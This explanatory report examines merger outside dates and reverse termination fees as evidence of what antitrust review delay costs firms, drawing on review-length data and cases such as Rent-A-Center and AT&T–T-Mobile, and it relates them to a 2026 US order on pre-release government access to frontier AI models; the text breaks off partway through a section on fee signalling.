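# Outside dates and reverse termination fees as measures of what regulatory delay costs firms

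## Why do merger agreements put a price on regulatory delay?

Outside dates and reverse termination fees are terms in merger agreements, the contracts by which one company (the buyer) agrees to acquire another (the target). The outside date, also called the end date or drop-dead date, is the date after which either side may end the agreement if the deal has not closed. A reverse termination fee is a sum the buyer owes the target if the deal fails for a stated reason, which in this report is the lack of antitrust approval unless the text names another. Large mergers can wait a year or more for approval, so companies bargain over both terms to settle in advance who bears the loss if approval is late or never comes.

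Outside dates are set in months and reverse termination fees in dollars, by people who know the businesses involved. These terms may therefore be evidence of what a firm loses when a regulator makes it wait, which is hard to observe directly. AI developers now have a reason to care about that loss, because a US executive order of June 2026 asks them to give the government up to 30 days with certain new models before release.

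### Signing and closing

After two companies sign a merger agreement, some time passes before the deal closes and the money and shares change hands. Part of that time goes to routine steps, as the target's shareholders vote, the buyer raises the money, and lenders give their consent. In a large deal between competitors, antitrust review usually takes longer than all of these steps.

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the buyer and seller in most large US deals must file forms with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ), then wait before closing. The FTC's guide for merging companies gives the waiting period as 30 days, or 15 days for a bankruptcy sale or a cash tender offer, in which the buyer offers cash directly to the target's shareholders. The U.S. Code (2017) lets the agencies end this period early or extend it.

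The agencies extend the waiting period with a second request. One of the two agencies takes each case, and if its initial review raises competition concerns, it can demand much more information, which opens an in-depth review. According to the FTC's *Merger Review* page, a further 30-day waiting period starts only after the companies have produced the material and certified that they have substantially complied.

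The statutory "30 days" is a poor guide to how long a contested case takes. Dale Collins, who teaches merger law at Georgetown, lists the usual stages in his class notes as 30 days for the first wait, roughly 8 to 38 weeks to answer the second request, 30 days for the final wait, and then a "voluntary" extension that usually lasts a month and can reach three (Collins 2023). The total from filing ranges from a little under four months, without an extension, to nearly fourteen. The companies can decline the extension, but an agency that has run out of time can still sue.

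The government makes firms wait before merging because a bad merger is hard to reverse. Once two firms have combined their plants, staff and customer lists, separating them, which the FTC calls the "unscrambling of the eggs", may not restore the competition that the merger removed. The wait creates an interim period between signing and closing, when the firms have a contract to merge but must still operate as separate companies.

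Most deals clear antitrust review quickly. According to A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return*, a law firm's summary of the antitrust agencies' report to Congress, the agencies issued 41 second requests in fiscal 2025, or 2.1% of the 1,944 deals they could review. In about 90% of those 1,944 deals, neither agency opened a preliminary investigation. Larger deals were much more likely to receive a second request. Deals worth more than $500 million received 32 of the 41, and four of the 19 deals above $10 billion received one.

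### How long an in-depth review takes

The usual source for how long merger investigations last is a tracker that the law firm Dechert has kept since 2011. It covers "significant" investigations, which Dechert's *DAMITT Q1 2022* (2022) defines as reviews of notified US deals that end in a settlement with the agency, a lawsuit to block the deal, an official closing statement, or an abandoned deal that the agency announces in a press release. Dechert measures from the companies' announcement of the deal to the end of the investigation, excluding time in court.

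The figures for the past two and a half years come from Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026) and Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026).

| Investigations ending in | Average (months) | Median (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| 2025 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| First half of 2026 | 9.9 | 10.8 |

The 2025 average is the highest Dechert has recorded, but it covers only 16 investigations, including one of Safran's purchase of a business from RTX that lasted more than 23 months. Without that case the average would be about 11.6 months, the same as the median. In 2026, with nine investigations, a few quick reviews pulled the average down by more than two months while the median fell by less than one, so the typical review has sped up less than the drop in the average suggests.

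Dechert also reports that twelve reviews of deals announced in 2025 averaged 9.8 months, and takes this as growing evidence of a faster pace. But that average may be too low, since the sample can include only finished reviews and leaves out any slow ones from the same year that are still running.

A second reason to treat the tracker as a guide only to difficult cases is that Dechert's definition excludes the many in-depth reviews that agencies drop without announcing it. Another law firm, Akin, tries to include them by adding second requests that companies disclosed themselves. For the first half of 2026, Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) puts the average review at 9.1 months overall, with 9.9 months where the agency published the outcome, which matches Dechert, and 8.2 months where it did not. Akin can't see the reviews that neither side disclosed, so the true average for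 all second requests could be lower still.

Firms that expect to defend their deal in court need to allow more time. The two merger cases that reached a court decision in 2025 took an average of 204 days from complaint to ruling. Dechert therefore advises companies to allow about 10 months for the investigation and another 6 to 12 if they want to keep the right to litigate, or 16 to 22 months in all. Deals that also need approval in Europe may have to allow for a slower review, because the European Commission's two in-depth reviews that ended in 2025 averaged 15.5 months, according to Dechert.

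### What each side loses while it waits

Delay usually hurts the target first. Its employees do not know whether they will have jobs after the merger, and those with the best offers elsewhere can leave most easily. The buyer cannot yet employ them or give them orders. Customers put off long contracts because the target's products may disappear, and rival salespeople use that uncertainty against it. The target has also normally promised to run its business in the ordinary way, to make no large acquisition without the buyer's consent, and not to look for a better offer. Its shareholders wait for a price that the agreement fixed months ago.

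Delay harms the buyer in different ways. Banks charge the buyer to keep a promised loan available, and the promise has an expiry date. The savings and new products that justified the purchase arrive later. Managers spend time on document requests, and the buyer may hold off on other acquisitions in the same market for fear of strengthening the antitrust case against this one.

If the deal then collapses, the buyer still has the business it started with, but the target has been losing staff and customers for a year or more, and other bidders may wonder what is wrong with it. This partly explains why the buyer pays the target a fee when a deal fails to win approval.

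Losses during the wait need not build up evenly, either. *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), from ACT, a trade association for app makers and small technology firms, argues that an AI firm's advantage depends on getting data, talent and computing power quickly, so months of delay to a deal that supplies them "can prevent innovation outright, not just slow it." ACT advocates faster reviews, so its claim deserves some skepticism, but the underlying point is sound enough. A firm may lose very little from delay until a competitor arrives first.

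### An invented deal

Suppose a buyer agrees on 1 January to pay $5 billion for a target, with an outside date of 31 December that year. If only antitrust approval is missing on that date, either side may extend it by six months, to 30 June. If the agreement ends because approval has not come, the buyer owes the target a reverse termination fee of 5% of the price, or $250 million.

If approval arrives in late October, about the average for the first half of 2026, the deal closes with two months to spare, and the buyer pays $5 billion and no fee. If approval takes fifteen months, one side uses the extension, the deal closes at the end of March, and the buyer still pays $5 billion. The extra three months cost both companies something, but neither pays the other for them. If the agency sues in November and the case is still before the court on 30 June, either side may walk away, and if one does,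 the buyer owes $250 million. The eighteen months this agreement allows is towards the lower end of Dechert's allowance for a deal that has to go through litigation.

The basic deal contains no charge for lateness itself. The target could have asked for a ticking fee, which increases the purchase price for each day or month that closing is late. If the fee were $20 million for every month after 31 December, approval in month fifteen would raise the price to $5.06 billion.

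Companies negotiate a paid extension when the outside date is near. Suppose that date is 30 June, a ruling seems close, and the target has grown tired of waiting. The buyer might offer $50 million in cash, or raise the reverse termination fee from $250 million to $300 million, in return for a new outside date of 30 September. The companies would agree on a ticking fee on 1 January, before anyone knows how the review will go, but they would negotiate the extension in June, after eighteen months of experience with the review and perhaps with a rough idea of what the judge thinks.

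### Delay, refusal and the odds

All these terms depend on three quantities. The cost of delay is what a firm loses for each month it must wait, if approval eventually comes. The cost of refusal is what it loses if approval never comes, including the losses from waiting. The probability of refusal is the firm's estimate, at signing, of the chance that approval never comes. Collins's 2024 slides for lawyers advising on deals, *The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process*, draw a similar distinction between "inquiry risk", the risk that someone will challenge the deal's legality, and "substantive risk", the risk that the deal is in fact unlawful. A lawful merger can still carry high inquiry risk and be delayed for months.

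Write c for the monthly cost of delay, m for the number of months, R for the cost of refusal and p for its probability. What a firm should expect to lose to the review is then

(1 − p) × c × m + p × R

For a ten-month review with c at $20 million, p at 10% and R at $600 million, the expected loss is $240 million, of which $180 million comes from delay and $60 million from refusal. The total is also $240 million with c at $10 million, p at 25% and R at $660 million, but then $75 million comes from delay and $165 million from refusal. Someone who knew only the total could not tell whether a month of waiting cost the firm $10 million or $20 million.

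The reverse termination fee doesn't measure the cost of delay either. Dividing the hypothetical deal's $250 million fee by the twelve months to its outside date gives about $21 million a month, but the buyer owes the fee only if the deal fails to get regulatory approval. It owes the same amount whether a court blocks the deal in month eight or the agreement lapses in month eighteen.

The length of reviews and the risk of refusal move separately. By Dechert's count, the number of significant US investigations that ended with the companies abandoning the deal fell from nine in 2024 to one in 2025, while the average duration of investigations rose by a month. Refusal risk can also vary much more than duration. Dechert reported that five of the six investigations that ended in the first quarter of 2022 led to a lawsuit or an abandoned deal. Of the 16 in-depth reviews that Akin tracked to an end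 in the first half of 2026, two ended in abandonment and none in a federal lawsuit. Some risk remains even after federal clearance because state attorneys general can sue on their own, as they did this year after DOJ cleared Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery.

Delay can also end a deal. Dechert examined a decade of in-depth European reviews and found that 67% of those lasting more than 20 months from announcement ended with the deal blocked or abandoned. One possible explanation is that hard cases take longer. Another, which Dechert offers, is that the companies reached their outside dates. If so, some of those deals ended without a regulator formally refusing them.

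### Release holds

A release hold is a period during which an AI developer may not, or agrees not to, release a finished model while a government examines it. The main US example is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days. These are models whose hacking and other cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the agencies set through classified tests. An earlier draft had 90 days, which was cut to 30 after industry objected, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", a selected group with early access, so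 the public may wait longer. Section 3(c) states that the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

On paper, a developer that takes part faces at most 30 days of delay and no possibility of refusal. The order has no equivalent of a second request that could extend the 30 days to ten months. It is harder to know how the arrangement works in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not itself define a covered frontier model. The administration finalised the framework by early August but kept it confidential, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing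 System*, a title in tension with section 3(c).

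## How long do merging firms agree to wait for approval?

Merging firms set an outside date in their agreement, which limits how long they must wait for approval, along with rules for extending it. The rules matter as much as the date, because they can require a firm to keep waiting six months or a year past the first outside date.

### The clause, step by step

The wording of one such clause decided a 2019 Delaware case, *Vintage Rodeo Parent, LLC v. Rent-A-Center, Inc.* In June 2018 Vintage Capital, an investment firm, agreed to buy Rent-A-Center, a chain of about 2,400 stores where customers rent consumer goods and own them after enough payments. Vintage already controlled Buddy's, a smaller rival with close to 300 locations, so both companies expected a long FTC review. Vice Chancellor Glasscock's opinion (2019) sets out the deal's terms in detail.

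The companies signed on 17 June 2018 and set the first outside date, which they called the End Date, at 11:59 p.m. on 17 December. If the merger had not closed by then, either company could end the agreement "upon written notice to the other party". Until one of them gave notice, the agreement stayed in force and both companies still had to work towards closing. A deal can therefore close after its outside date, though each side knows that the other can leave at any time.

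Either company could also extend the date without the other's consent, first to 17 March 2019 and then to 17 June, if the antitrust waiting period was still running or a law or court order blocked the deal. An extension bound both companies. Neither could extend the date if the only obstacle was not a legal one, such as a delay in the buyer's financing after the FTC had cleared the deal.

To use the right, a company had to deliver written notice to particular people before the deadline. Notice to Rent-A-Center had to reach its general counsel and certain outside lawyers.

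The last part of the clause barred "any party whose breach of any provision" caused the merger to miss the date from ending the agreement. Without this rule, a buyer that changed its mind could answer the second request slowly, let the date pass and leave. Vintage accused Rent-A-Center of breaking its promise to make reasonable efforts, but Glasscock replied that even if it had, the merger missed the date because the FTC was still reviewing it.

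Merger agreements differ in how the outside date can be extended. *Sample Antitrust-Related Provisions in M&A Agreements* (Collins 2018) collects clauses that let only the buyer extend it, only the seller, or either, and others that extend it automatically. Some allow an extension only if the missing approval is "reasonably capable of being satisfied", which stops one side from prolonging a hopeless deal.

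Automatic extensions of the outside date have become more common. In *U.S. Regulatory Merger Control Regimes* (2022), Hall and Fiore, partners at the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, found them in nearly 39% of US public mergers worth more than $100 million in 2022, up from 14% in 2018. Among deals that needed an antitrust filing and specified what the firms must do to win approval, the share with an antitrust extension rose from 56% in 2021 to 68% in 2022, while the average time to the first outside date fell slightly. Firms seem to want a tight deadline for everything except regulatory approval, which is sensible because they have some control over votes and financing but very little over an agency.

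### How much time firms allow

Hall and Fiore's group includes about 85% of public deals, most of which never face an in-depth review. For those that do, Dechert's *DAMITT Q1 2025* (2025) gives the average time from announcement to the final outside date, including extensions. The table compares that time with the average length of a significant investigation.

| Investigations ending in | Final outside date (months) | Review (months) | Margin (months) |
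|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 11.6 | 8.1 (average for 2011–2016) | 3.5 |
| 2019 | 14.5 | 11.9 | 2.6 |
| 2024 | 18.5 | 11.3 | 7.2 |

The time until the outside date and the length of the review both increased until 2019. After that, reviews became a little shorter, but firms added another four months to their outside dates. The two columns don't cover exactly the same deals, because Dechert can read only the agreements that firms make public, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

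The most likely explanation is that firms began to plan for a trial. Dechert found that under the Biden administration, an investigation that led to a lawsuit took 11.6 months on average from announcement to complaint. The two court rulings of 2025 took another 204 days on average, which brings the total to about 18.3 months, almost exactly the 2024 outside date. An average contested deal would have had time for one ruling but not for an appeal. Firms had good reason to expect a lawsuit, since the agencies settled 25 merger cases in 2021 and 2022 but only four in the next two years, when lawsuits and abandoned deals made up nearly 86% of outcomes.

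The latest figure is for 2024. If firms still allowed 18.5 months, that would exceed the average review by about six months in 2025 and by eight to nine months in the first half of 2026. Newer agreements may well allow less time, since the agencies have gone back to accepting settlements. Any such change will appear late in the series, because the series sorts deals by the year in which the investigation ended, and firms whose reviews ended in 2024 had mostly set their dates in 2022 or 2023.

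Even a generous outside date can expire too soon. *Leaving Time to Litigate* (Malone and Thresher, 2018), written by lawyers at Latham & Watkins, lists six large deals from 2015 onwards in which the government's challenge outlasted the original outside date.

| Deal | First outside date (months after signing) | Last outside date (months after signing) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halliburton–Baker Hughes | 11.5 | 17.5 | Ended May 2016, the day after the last date |
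| Aetna–Humana | 12 | 19.5 | Abandoned February 2017 after losing at trial |
| Anthem–Cigna | 18 | 21 | Cigna left in May 2017 after a trial loss |
| AT&T–Time Warner | 12 | 20 | Closed June 2018 after winning at trial |

AT&T made a concession to close its purchase of Time Warner before the outside date, even though it had won in court. The judge scheduled the trial for March 2018 and warned that he would not rule by 22 April, when the companies' last extension expired. They extended the date to 21 June, and he ruled for them on 12 June. The DOJ could have sought an emergency order that would have delayed the closing past the new date. It agreed not to, and in return AT&T agreed to run Time Warner's Turner Broadcasting as a separate business until 2019.

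When a deal collapsed, the seller tended to be the one that ended it. GE ended the sale of its appliance business to Electrolux, Cigna ended its deal with Anthem, and Malone and Thresher think that Baker Hughes probably ended its own deal. They found no buyer that did so. Waiting may well hurt sellers more than buyers, but sellers also had termination fees to collect, and Baker Hughes received $3.5 billion.

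### What the date reveals

Two firms that agree to an outside date eighteen months away have each decided, on what they knew at signing, that they would rather be tied to the deal for that long than be free to leave sooner. Their choice is some evidence of what they expected delay to cost, because a firm that expected a year of waiting to wipe out its gain from the merger would be unlikely to agree to eighteen months.

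But the outside date also depends on other considerations, probably most of all the chance of a lawsuit. In 2022, 74% of the agreements in Hall and Fiore's higher-risk group required the buyer to fight a challenge in court, and that promise is worth little if the outside date arrives before the trial. If two buyers each lose $10 million for every month of delay but only one expects a lawsuit, that buyer could reasonably agree to twenty months and the other to twelve. The dates would then differ because of the buyers' forecasts, since a month of delay costs them the same.

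A late outside date can even shorten the wait. Dechert argues that when the date is close, an agency can stop a deal by delaying until it passes, without having to win in court. Extra months remove that option, so a firm may insist on two years in the hope of needing only ten months.

Financing and bargaining also affect the outside date. A buyer that relies on a bank's promise to lend gains little from an outside date after that promise expires, and the target may resist a long commitment. Malone and Thresher considered a rule that neither side may leave while a case is pending, which would remove the problem. They doubted that firms would accept it, partly because nobody can predict what they will want 18 to 24 months ahead, and partly because the target could lose customers during a long review of uncertain length. If the target prefers 12 months and the buyer 24, they might settle on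 18 in exchange for a higher price, and an outsider would see only a date that neither firm preferred.

A short date is also hard to interpret. It may mean that a long wait would harm the target, or that the target wants to push the buyer into remedies, such as selling overlapping stores. A buyer with little time cannot hold out for a better settlement. Some clauses in Collins's collection explicitly require settlement talks to finish early enough for the deal to close by the termination date.

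In its merger agreement with Rent-A-Center, Vintage promised commercially reasonable efforts to remove every antitrust obstacle, up to and including selling Buddy's, but the companies hoped to avoid selling all of it. They expected to have nearly all the FTC's material ready by mid-November 2018 but agreed not to certify that they had complied, because certifying would have started the agency's deadline and might have rushed it into a lawsuit. In December they sent the FTC a paper arguing that a full sale was unnecessary. The firms therefore chose part of the delay, because they thought a slower review would leave them with more of the business. Counting every month of the review as a cost the FTC imposed would overstate what regulatory delay cost them.

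### Alcon and LENSAR

In March 2025 Alcon, an eye-care company, agreed to buy LENSAR, the maker of a laser system for cataract surgery, for about $356 million. The outside date was 23 April 2026, with a possible extension to 23 July, according to Eyewire's *Alcon and Lensar Agree to Terminate Merger Agreement*. The firms therefore had thirteen months to close the deal, or sixteen with the extension. Both periods are shorter than the 2024 average and the 18 to 24 months that Dechert was recommending in spring 2025 to firms that wanted time for a trial.

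Alcon and LENSAR ended their merger agreement on 16 March 2026, more than five weeks before the first outside date. Alcon blamed "the delay and associated costs of this extended regulatory review", which it said had made the purchase unattractive "in light of the Federal Trade Commission's opposition". LENSAR said approval was unlikely by April or by July. Its chief executive, Nick Curtis, also mentioned the FTC's intention to challenge the deal, in a statement carried in Ophthalmology Management's *Alcon and Lensar Agree to Terminate Merger Agreement*.

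Delay alone can't explain the decision, because the agreement still had four months to run with the extension. But the FTC appeared ready to sue, according to a review of the quarter's cases in McDermott Will & Schulte's *Global M&A trends* (2026). If it had sued on the day the deal ended and the case had moved at the average pace of 2025, the ruling would have come in early October, more than two months after the last outside date. To continue, Alcon would have needed LENSAR to agree to a later outside date and would have had to pay for a trial it might lose.

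Alcon's statement is about the clearest public example of a firm naming the cost of delay as its reason for leaving a merger. But it is a buyer's account of its own failed deal, and Alcon had an obvious motive to blame the regulator's pace rather than admit that it might have lost in court. Alcon could not recover the year already spent on the review. By leaving, it avoided a further wait with a high chance of refusal at the end, and its statement doesn't separate the effect of the wait from the effect of the likely refusal. LENSAR kept a $10 million deposit.

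### The notice that Vintage forgot

Rent-A-Center's board met on 5 and 6 December 2018, less than two weeks before the outside date. The company's results had improved since June, and the directors no longer thought the sale to Vintage, at a fixed $15 a share, served their shareholders. They could not end the agreement if Vintage extended the date, which their lawyers expected it to do. The board decided not to extend the date itself, and to end the agreement if Vintage did not extend it either. It kept the decision confidential and told managers to keep working on the merger in the meantime.

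No notice came, and at 6:55 a.m. on 18 December Rent-A-Center's chief executive emailed Vintage to end the agreement and demand a reverse termination fee of $126.5 million. Vintage sued three days later, arguing that both companies had plainly been working towards a closing in 2019. They had promised the FTC not to close until 45 days after certifying that they had complied, and Rent-A-Center had sent over a financial model that assumed a closing on 31 January. Vintage claimed that these documents amounted to notice.

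Glasscock disagreed in his opinion of 14 March 2019. He reasoned that planning to close after the outside date was different from binding both companies until a later date, and that the agreement already required the planning. The companies could have written in an automatic extension but had not. Rent-A-Center did not have to remind Vintage of Vintage's rights, since it had no reason to think that Vintage had overlooked them. Vintage offered no evidence at trial of why it had sent no notice, and the judge concluded that its people "simply forgot".

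The case suggests that an outside date does not always mark the point where waiting becomes too expensive. Rent-A-Center left because its business had improved and it was worth more on its own than the price it had agreed six months earlier. If its results had worsened, the board would presumably have extended the date. Whether a firm wants to extend depends heavily on how its value changes during the wait, which no one can know at signing.

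The dispute over the fee was harder to settle. Read literally, the agreement required Vintage to pay if either company ended it at the outside date without antitrust approval, and that had happened. The fee was 15.75% of Rent-A-Center's $803 million equity value, which Glasscock called "enormous". Vintage's expert put it at two to three times the average for comparable deals, while Rent-A-Center's expert replied that such fees depend on the deal and that others had been as large. B. Riley, the financial firm that had guaranteed the payment, argued that the fee was an unenforceable penalty unrelated to any real loss.

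Glasscock questioned whether the companies had meant the fee to apply when the target leaves and the buyer "remains willing and able to proceed toward closing," a point neither side had pressed. He upheld the termination, left the fee undecided and asked for further argument. Rent-A-Center maintained that the agreement's "clear terms" entitled it to the $126.5 million fee. On those terms, it would have collected the fee because an approval was missing, after choosing to leave a deal its board no longer wanted.

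## What does a reverse termination fee pay for, and how large is it?

As the Rent-A-Center dispute showed, what a reverse termination fee pays for depends first on which events oblige the buyer to pay it.

### When the buyer owes the fee

Some merger agreements require the buyer to pay a fee if a court or agency blocks the deal with an order that can no longer be appealed. According to Weinstein's article *Anticompetitive Merger Review*, the insurer Cigna accepted such a term in 2018 when it agreed to buy Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug plans. If either company had ended the agreement because of such an order, Cigna would have owed $2.1 billion within two business days.

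Other agreements require the buyer to pay if the outside date passes without approval. CVS, the pharmacy chain, agreed to pay the insurer Aetna $2.1 billion if their merger had not received antitrust approval by 3 June 2019, the latest outside date their agreement allowed.

The outside date is the more common trigger. Edward Rock, a law professor at New York University, reports in Analysis Group's *The Use of Reverse Termination Fees in Merger Reviews* that the outside date triggered nearly all the fees he found in deals that had received second requests. Weinstein describes a 2008 study by Darren Tucker and Kevin Yingling of 31 agreements with antitrust fees. Only two buyers had paid, both because the outside date arrived without approval. A buyer can therefore owe the fee even if the agency never sues.

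AT&T's failed deal to buy T-Mobile USA from Deutsche Telekom combined both triggers. Under the *Stock Purchase Agreement* (2011), either company could leave if a permanent order against the deal became final, or if the deal had not closed by 20 March 2012, a year after signing. Either could extend that date to June and then to September if an executive certified that approval was still "meaningfully possible". If either company left on one of these grounds, AT&T owed the fee, provided that a regulatory condition was unmet and every other closing condition was either met or unmet because of AT&T's own breach.

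A fee can also have tiers, with one amount for a final order and another for a missed date. *Antitrust Breakup Fees*, by Albertson, Cogen and colleagues, reviewed 42 deals from 2023 with publicly disclosed fees and found tiers in only one. In a few agreements, the fee rises over time instead.

### What the fee replaces

A target that has received the fee can usually claim little else. Under the *Stock Purchase Agreement* between AT&T and Deutsche Telekom, the fee package was Deutsche Telekom's "sole and exclusive remedy" if AT&T paid the cash, signed a roaming agreement and tried in good faith to hand over the other assets it had promised. Deutsche Telekom could still sue for fraud or ask a court to make AT&T deliver what it owed. The agreement generally preserved claims for wilful breach, but not where the fee applied. AT&T would have owed the same package if Deutsche Telekom had ended the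 agreement after AT&T broke certain promises in bad faith.

The fee therefore limits the buyer's loss as well as compensating the target. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, argues that a buyer can also treat the fee as an option, paying it to walk away before the outside date for any reason. Whether a buyer can do this depends on which events trigger the fee. AT&T could not pay to leave early, because its agreement required a final order or a missed outside date, and Deutsche Telekom could ask a court to enforce the contract until one of those occurred.

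AT&T and Deutsche Telekom ended the agreement by mutual consent, which AT&T recorded in a letter on 19 December 2011, three months before the outside date and with no final court order (AT&T, 2011). Mutual consent did not trigger the fee under the agreement, but AT&T paid it anyway, presumably because Deutsche Telekom would not otherwise have agreed to end the deal.

A reverse termination fee is one of several ways for a target to shift antitrust risk to the buyer. The strongest is a "hell or high water" clause, which obliges the buyer to do whatever the agencies demand, including selling businesses. Some versions may require the buyer to pay the full price if the agencies block the deal. Sher, Coffman and Keck, in *Risk Allocation in Merger Agreements in an Era of Increased Enforcement*, found such clauses in three of the 26 high-risk deals they studied from 2019, compared with nine of the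 36 low-risk ones. Buyers seem more willing to accept these clauses when they don't expect the agencies to demand much.

A buyer that wants to decide what to sell and whether to go to court can offer a reverse termination fee instead of a hell-or-high-water clause, which commits it to do whatever is needed to win approval. The latest figures are consistent with buyers making this trade. *Changing gears*, which covers the law firm A&O Shearman's research on private deals worldwide, reports that hell-or-high-water clauses fell to 12% of deals with an antitrust condition in 2025, while the share with fees nearly doubled to a quarter.

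The older evidence suggests the opposite. Sher and colleagues studied more than 700 agreements from 2004 to 2019 and found that deals with a fee are likely to require litigation or strict divestitures as well. A few of the 2023 deals that Albertson and colleagues reviewed had both a fee and a hell-or-high-water clause. The terms tend to appear together, probably because a target that expects trouble asks for every protection it can get. Within a single negotiation, a buyer can still offer more of one protection in exchange for less of another.

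### How large the fees are

Estimates of the share of deals with a reverse termination fee vary from one in eight to two in three, mostly because the sources count different deals.

| Source | Deals counted | Share with a fee | Size of fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A&O Shearman's *Antitrust Reverse Termination Fees* (2019) | 1,305 negotiated deals, 2005 to September 2019 | 12.1% | Average 5.2%, median 4.4% |
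| Rock | Deals with a second request | About two-thirds | Median 4–5% |
| Dechert | Significant US investigations with public agreements | 37% in Trump's first term, 64% under Biden | Median about 3–5% |
| Albertson and colleagues | 42 public deals of 2023, all with fees | Not applicable | Median 5% |
| A&O Shearman | Private deals of 2025 conditional on antitrust approval | About a quarter | Average 8% |

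Rock's median comes from *How Reverse Breakup Fees Can Affect Antitrust Approval*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post in which two law professors summarize their own research.

The 1,305 deals include many that gave an agency no reason for concern. Weinstein notes that the underlying database includes any deal above $400 million with a US public target and a filed agreement. Rock and Dechert start from deals that an agency investigated in depth, so their targets had more reason to ask for protection. Rock also counts reviews that ended without a public announcement, which Dechert leaves out. The two may cover different years, which matters because Dechert's share rose by more than two-thirds from one administration to the next.

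The size of the fee varies less when measured by the median. Fees in the 2005–2019 sample ranged from 0.1% to 39.8% of deal value, and a few very large ones pulled the average above the median. Among deals signed from 2015 onwards, the highest fee was 12.5%, and the average fell to 4.7% while the median stayed at 4.4%.

A&O Shearman's 8% is also an average, and it comes from private deals, whose terms the parties don't have to publish. It is a percentage of enterprise value, which includes a company's debt as well as its equity. The same fee should be a larger percentage of equity alone, so the choice of measure cannot explain why the figure is high.

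Albertson and colleagues say that the largest deals generally carry proportionally smaller fees, but A&O Shearman found no statistically significant relation between the fee and the deal's value in a sample nearly four times as large.

Buyers seldom have to pay the fee. The A&O Shearman sample includes 75 deals signed from 2015 onwards that had one. By late 2019, 68 of them had finished their reviews, and 52 of those had cleared without a challenge. Four failed, three because courts stopped them and one because Walgreens gave up its purchase of Rite Aid in the face of agency opposition. On a $5 billion deal with a 4.4% fee, the buyer would risk $220 million, but if 4 in 68 such deals fail, the expected payment is about $13 million. A buyer that expects a lawsuit should put the odds of failure much higher.

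### Fees promised and fees paid

| Deal | Fee promised | Fee paid |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T–T-Mobile USA (2011) | $3 billion in cash, plus spectrum and a roaming agreement | All of it |
| Disney–Fox (2017) | $2.5 billion | None, because the deal closed |
| T-Mobile–Sprint (2018) | $600 million, or 2.3% of the price | None, because the deal closed |
| Adobe–Figma (2022) | $1 billion, or 5% of the price | All of it |
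| Google–Wiz (2025) | Reportedly a high fee, near 8–10% | None when A&O Shearman wrote, with the deal still pending |

The T-Mobile fee is hard to state as a single number because only part of it was cash. Deutsche Telekom (2011) announced $3 billion in cash, a long-term roaming agreement and a large package of mobile licences. T-Mobile USA later valued the licences at $1.2 billion, and Weinstein uses that figure to put the fee at $4.2 billion, or 10.8% of the $39 billion price. The cash alone was 7.7% of the price.

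Adobe, which makes design software, and Figma, a younger rival, agreed in December 2023 to end Adobe's $20 billion purchase of Figma, fifteen months after announcing it. Adobe was to pay Figma a $1 billion breakup fee (Nylen and Ford, 2023). It had clashed with regulators in Europe and Britain (Nylen and Ford, 2023), and said the companies saw "no clear path" to approval there (Adobe, 2023).

The figure for Google's purchase of Wiz, a cloud security company, has the weakest support in the table, because A&O Shearman says only that Google "reportedly" agreed to a fee similar to the 8–10% that Prosus, an investment group, promised the food-delivery firm Just Eat.

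A fee can also help a buyer win the target. Fox turned down a higher offer from Comcast and accepted Disney's, which included a $2.5 billion fee (Choi and Wickelgren, 2019, *Reverse Breakup Fees and Antitrust Approval*). Paramount's winning offer for Warner Bros. Discovery included a $7 billion fee.

### Insurance for the target

The simplest explanation is that the fee insures the target against losses while the deal is pending. T-Mobile lost customers to other carriers while AT&T fought the Justice Department. The deal's collapse freed T-Mobile to cut prices and modernise its network, and its market share grew from 9.3% in 2012 to 15.4% in 2016. The cash and spectrum AT&T paid as its fee presumably helped, although T-Mobile's new contracts and phones may have mattered as much.

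From this, Weinstein argues that the fee represents the parties' negotiated prediction of the competitive harm that the agreement will do to the target, and that the buyer gains from this harm. AT&T, for example, spent nine months with a weakened T-Mobile as a rival. A buyer in that position may pay partly for what Weinstein calls "competitive peace", even if it expects the agency to block the merger. If he is right, a fee could exceed the target's losses because it would also give the target some of the buyer's extra profit.

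Negotiators may not calculate so carefully. Afra Afsharipour, a law professor whose survey Weinstein discusses, found several deals in which the buyer's fee equalled the fee that the target would owe for leaving. Those two fees cover unrelated risks, so the match looks like a convenient compromise. Dechert also found that the median fee held steady over a decade in which firms' outside dates moved much later. If the fee were insurance, a longer possible wait should have raised it, but targets instead asked for a fee more often.

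Bargaining power also affects the amount. When T-Mobile agreed to buy Sprint in 2018, Sprint was in financial trouble, and some analysts thought it might not survive alone. Its fee was 2.3%, though the deal also had better odds of approval than AT&T's.

### An incentive for the buyer

The fee may also push the buyer to satisfy the agency. Suppose a merger is worth $150 million to the buyer, but an agency will approve it only if the buyer sells factories at a loss of $200 million. Without a fee, the buyer would abandon the deal rather than take a net loss of $50 million by closing it. With a fee of $100 million, abandoning the deal costs more than closing it, so the buyer sells the factories.

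A target that wants this effect will try to set the fee high enough that paying it would cost the buyer more than any concession the agency is likely to demand. If so, the fee reflects the cost of the likely remedy more than the target's losses while it waits.

In Tucker and Yingling's study of 31 deals, fees averaged 2.0% of the price where the agencies challenged the merger and 5.1% where they did not. The two fees that buyers paid averaged 1.8%. Large fees may have made buyers work harder to reach a settlement. But only ten deals faced a challenge, and buyers may instead have promised large fees when they expected no trouble.

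### A signal to the agency

Choi and Wickelgren, law professors at Michigan and Texas, ask what an agency could learn from the fee. Their model has a buyer, a target and an agency. The buyer knows whether its merger would harm competition, and the agency does not. The sequence is:

1. The buyer makes the target a single offer, consisting of a price and a fee.
2. The agency sees the contract and a free but imperfect warning sign, which appears more often when the merger is harmful.
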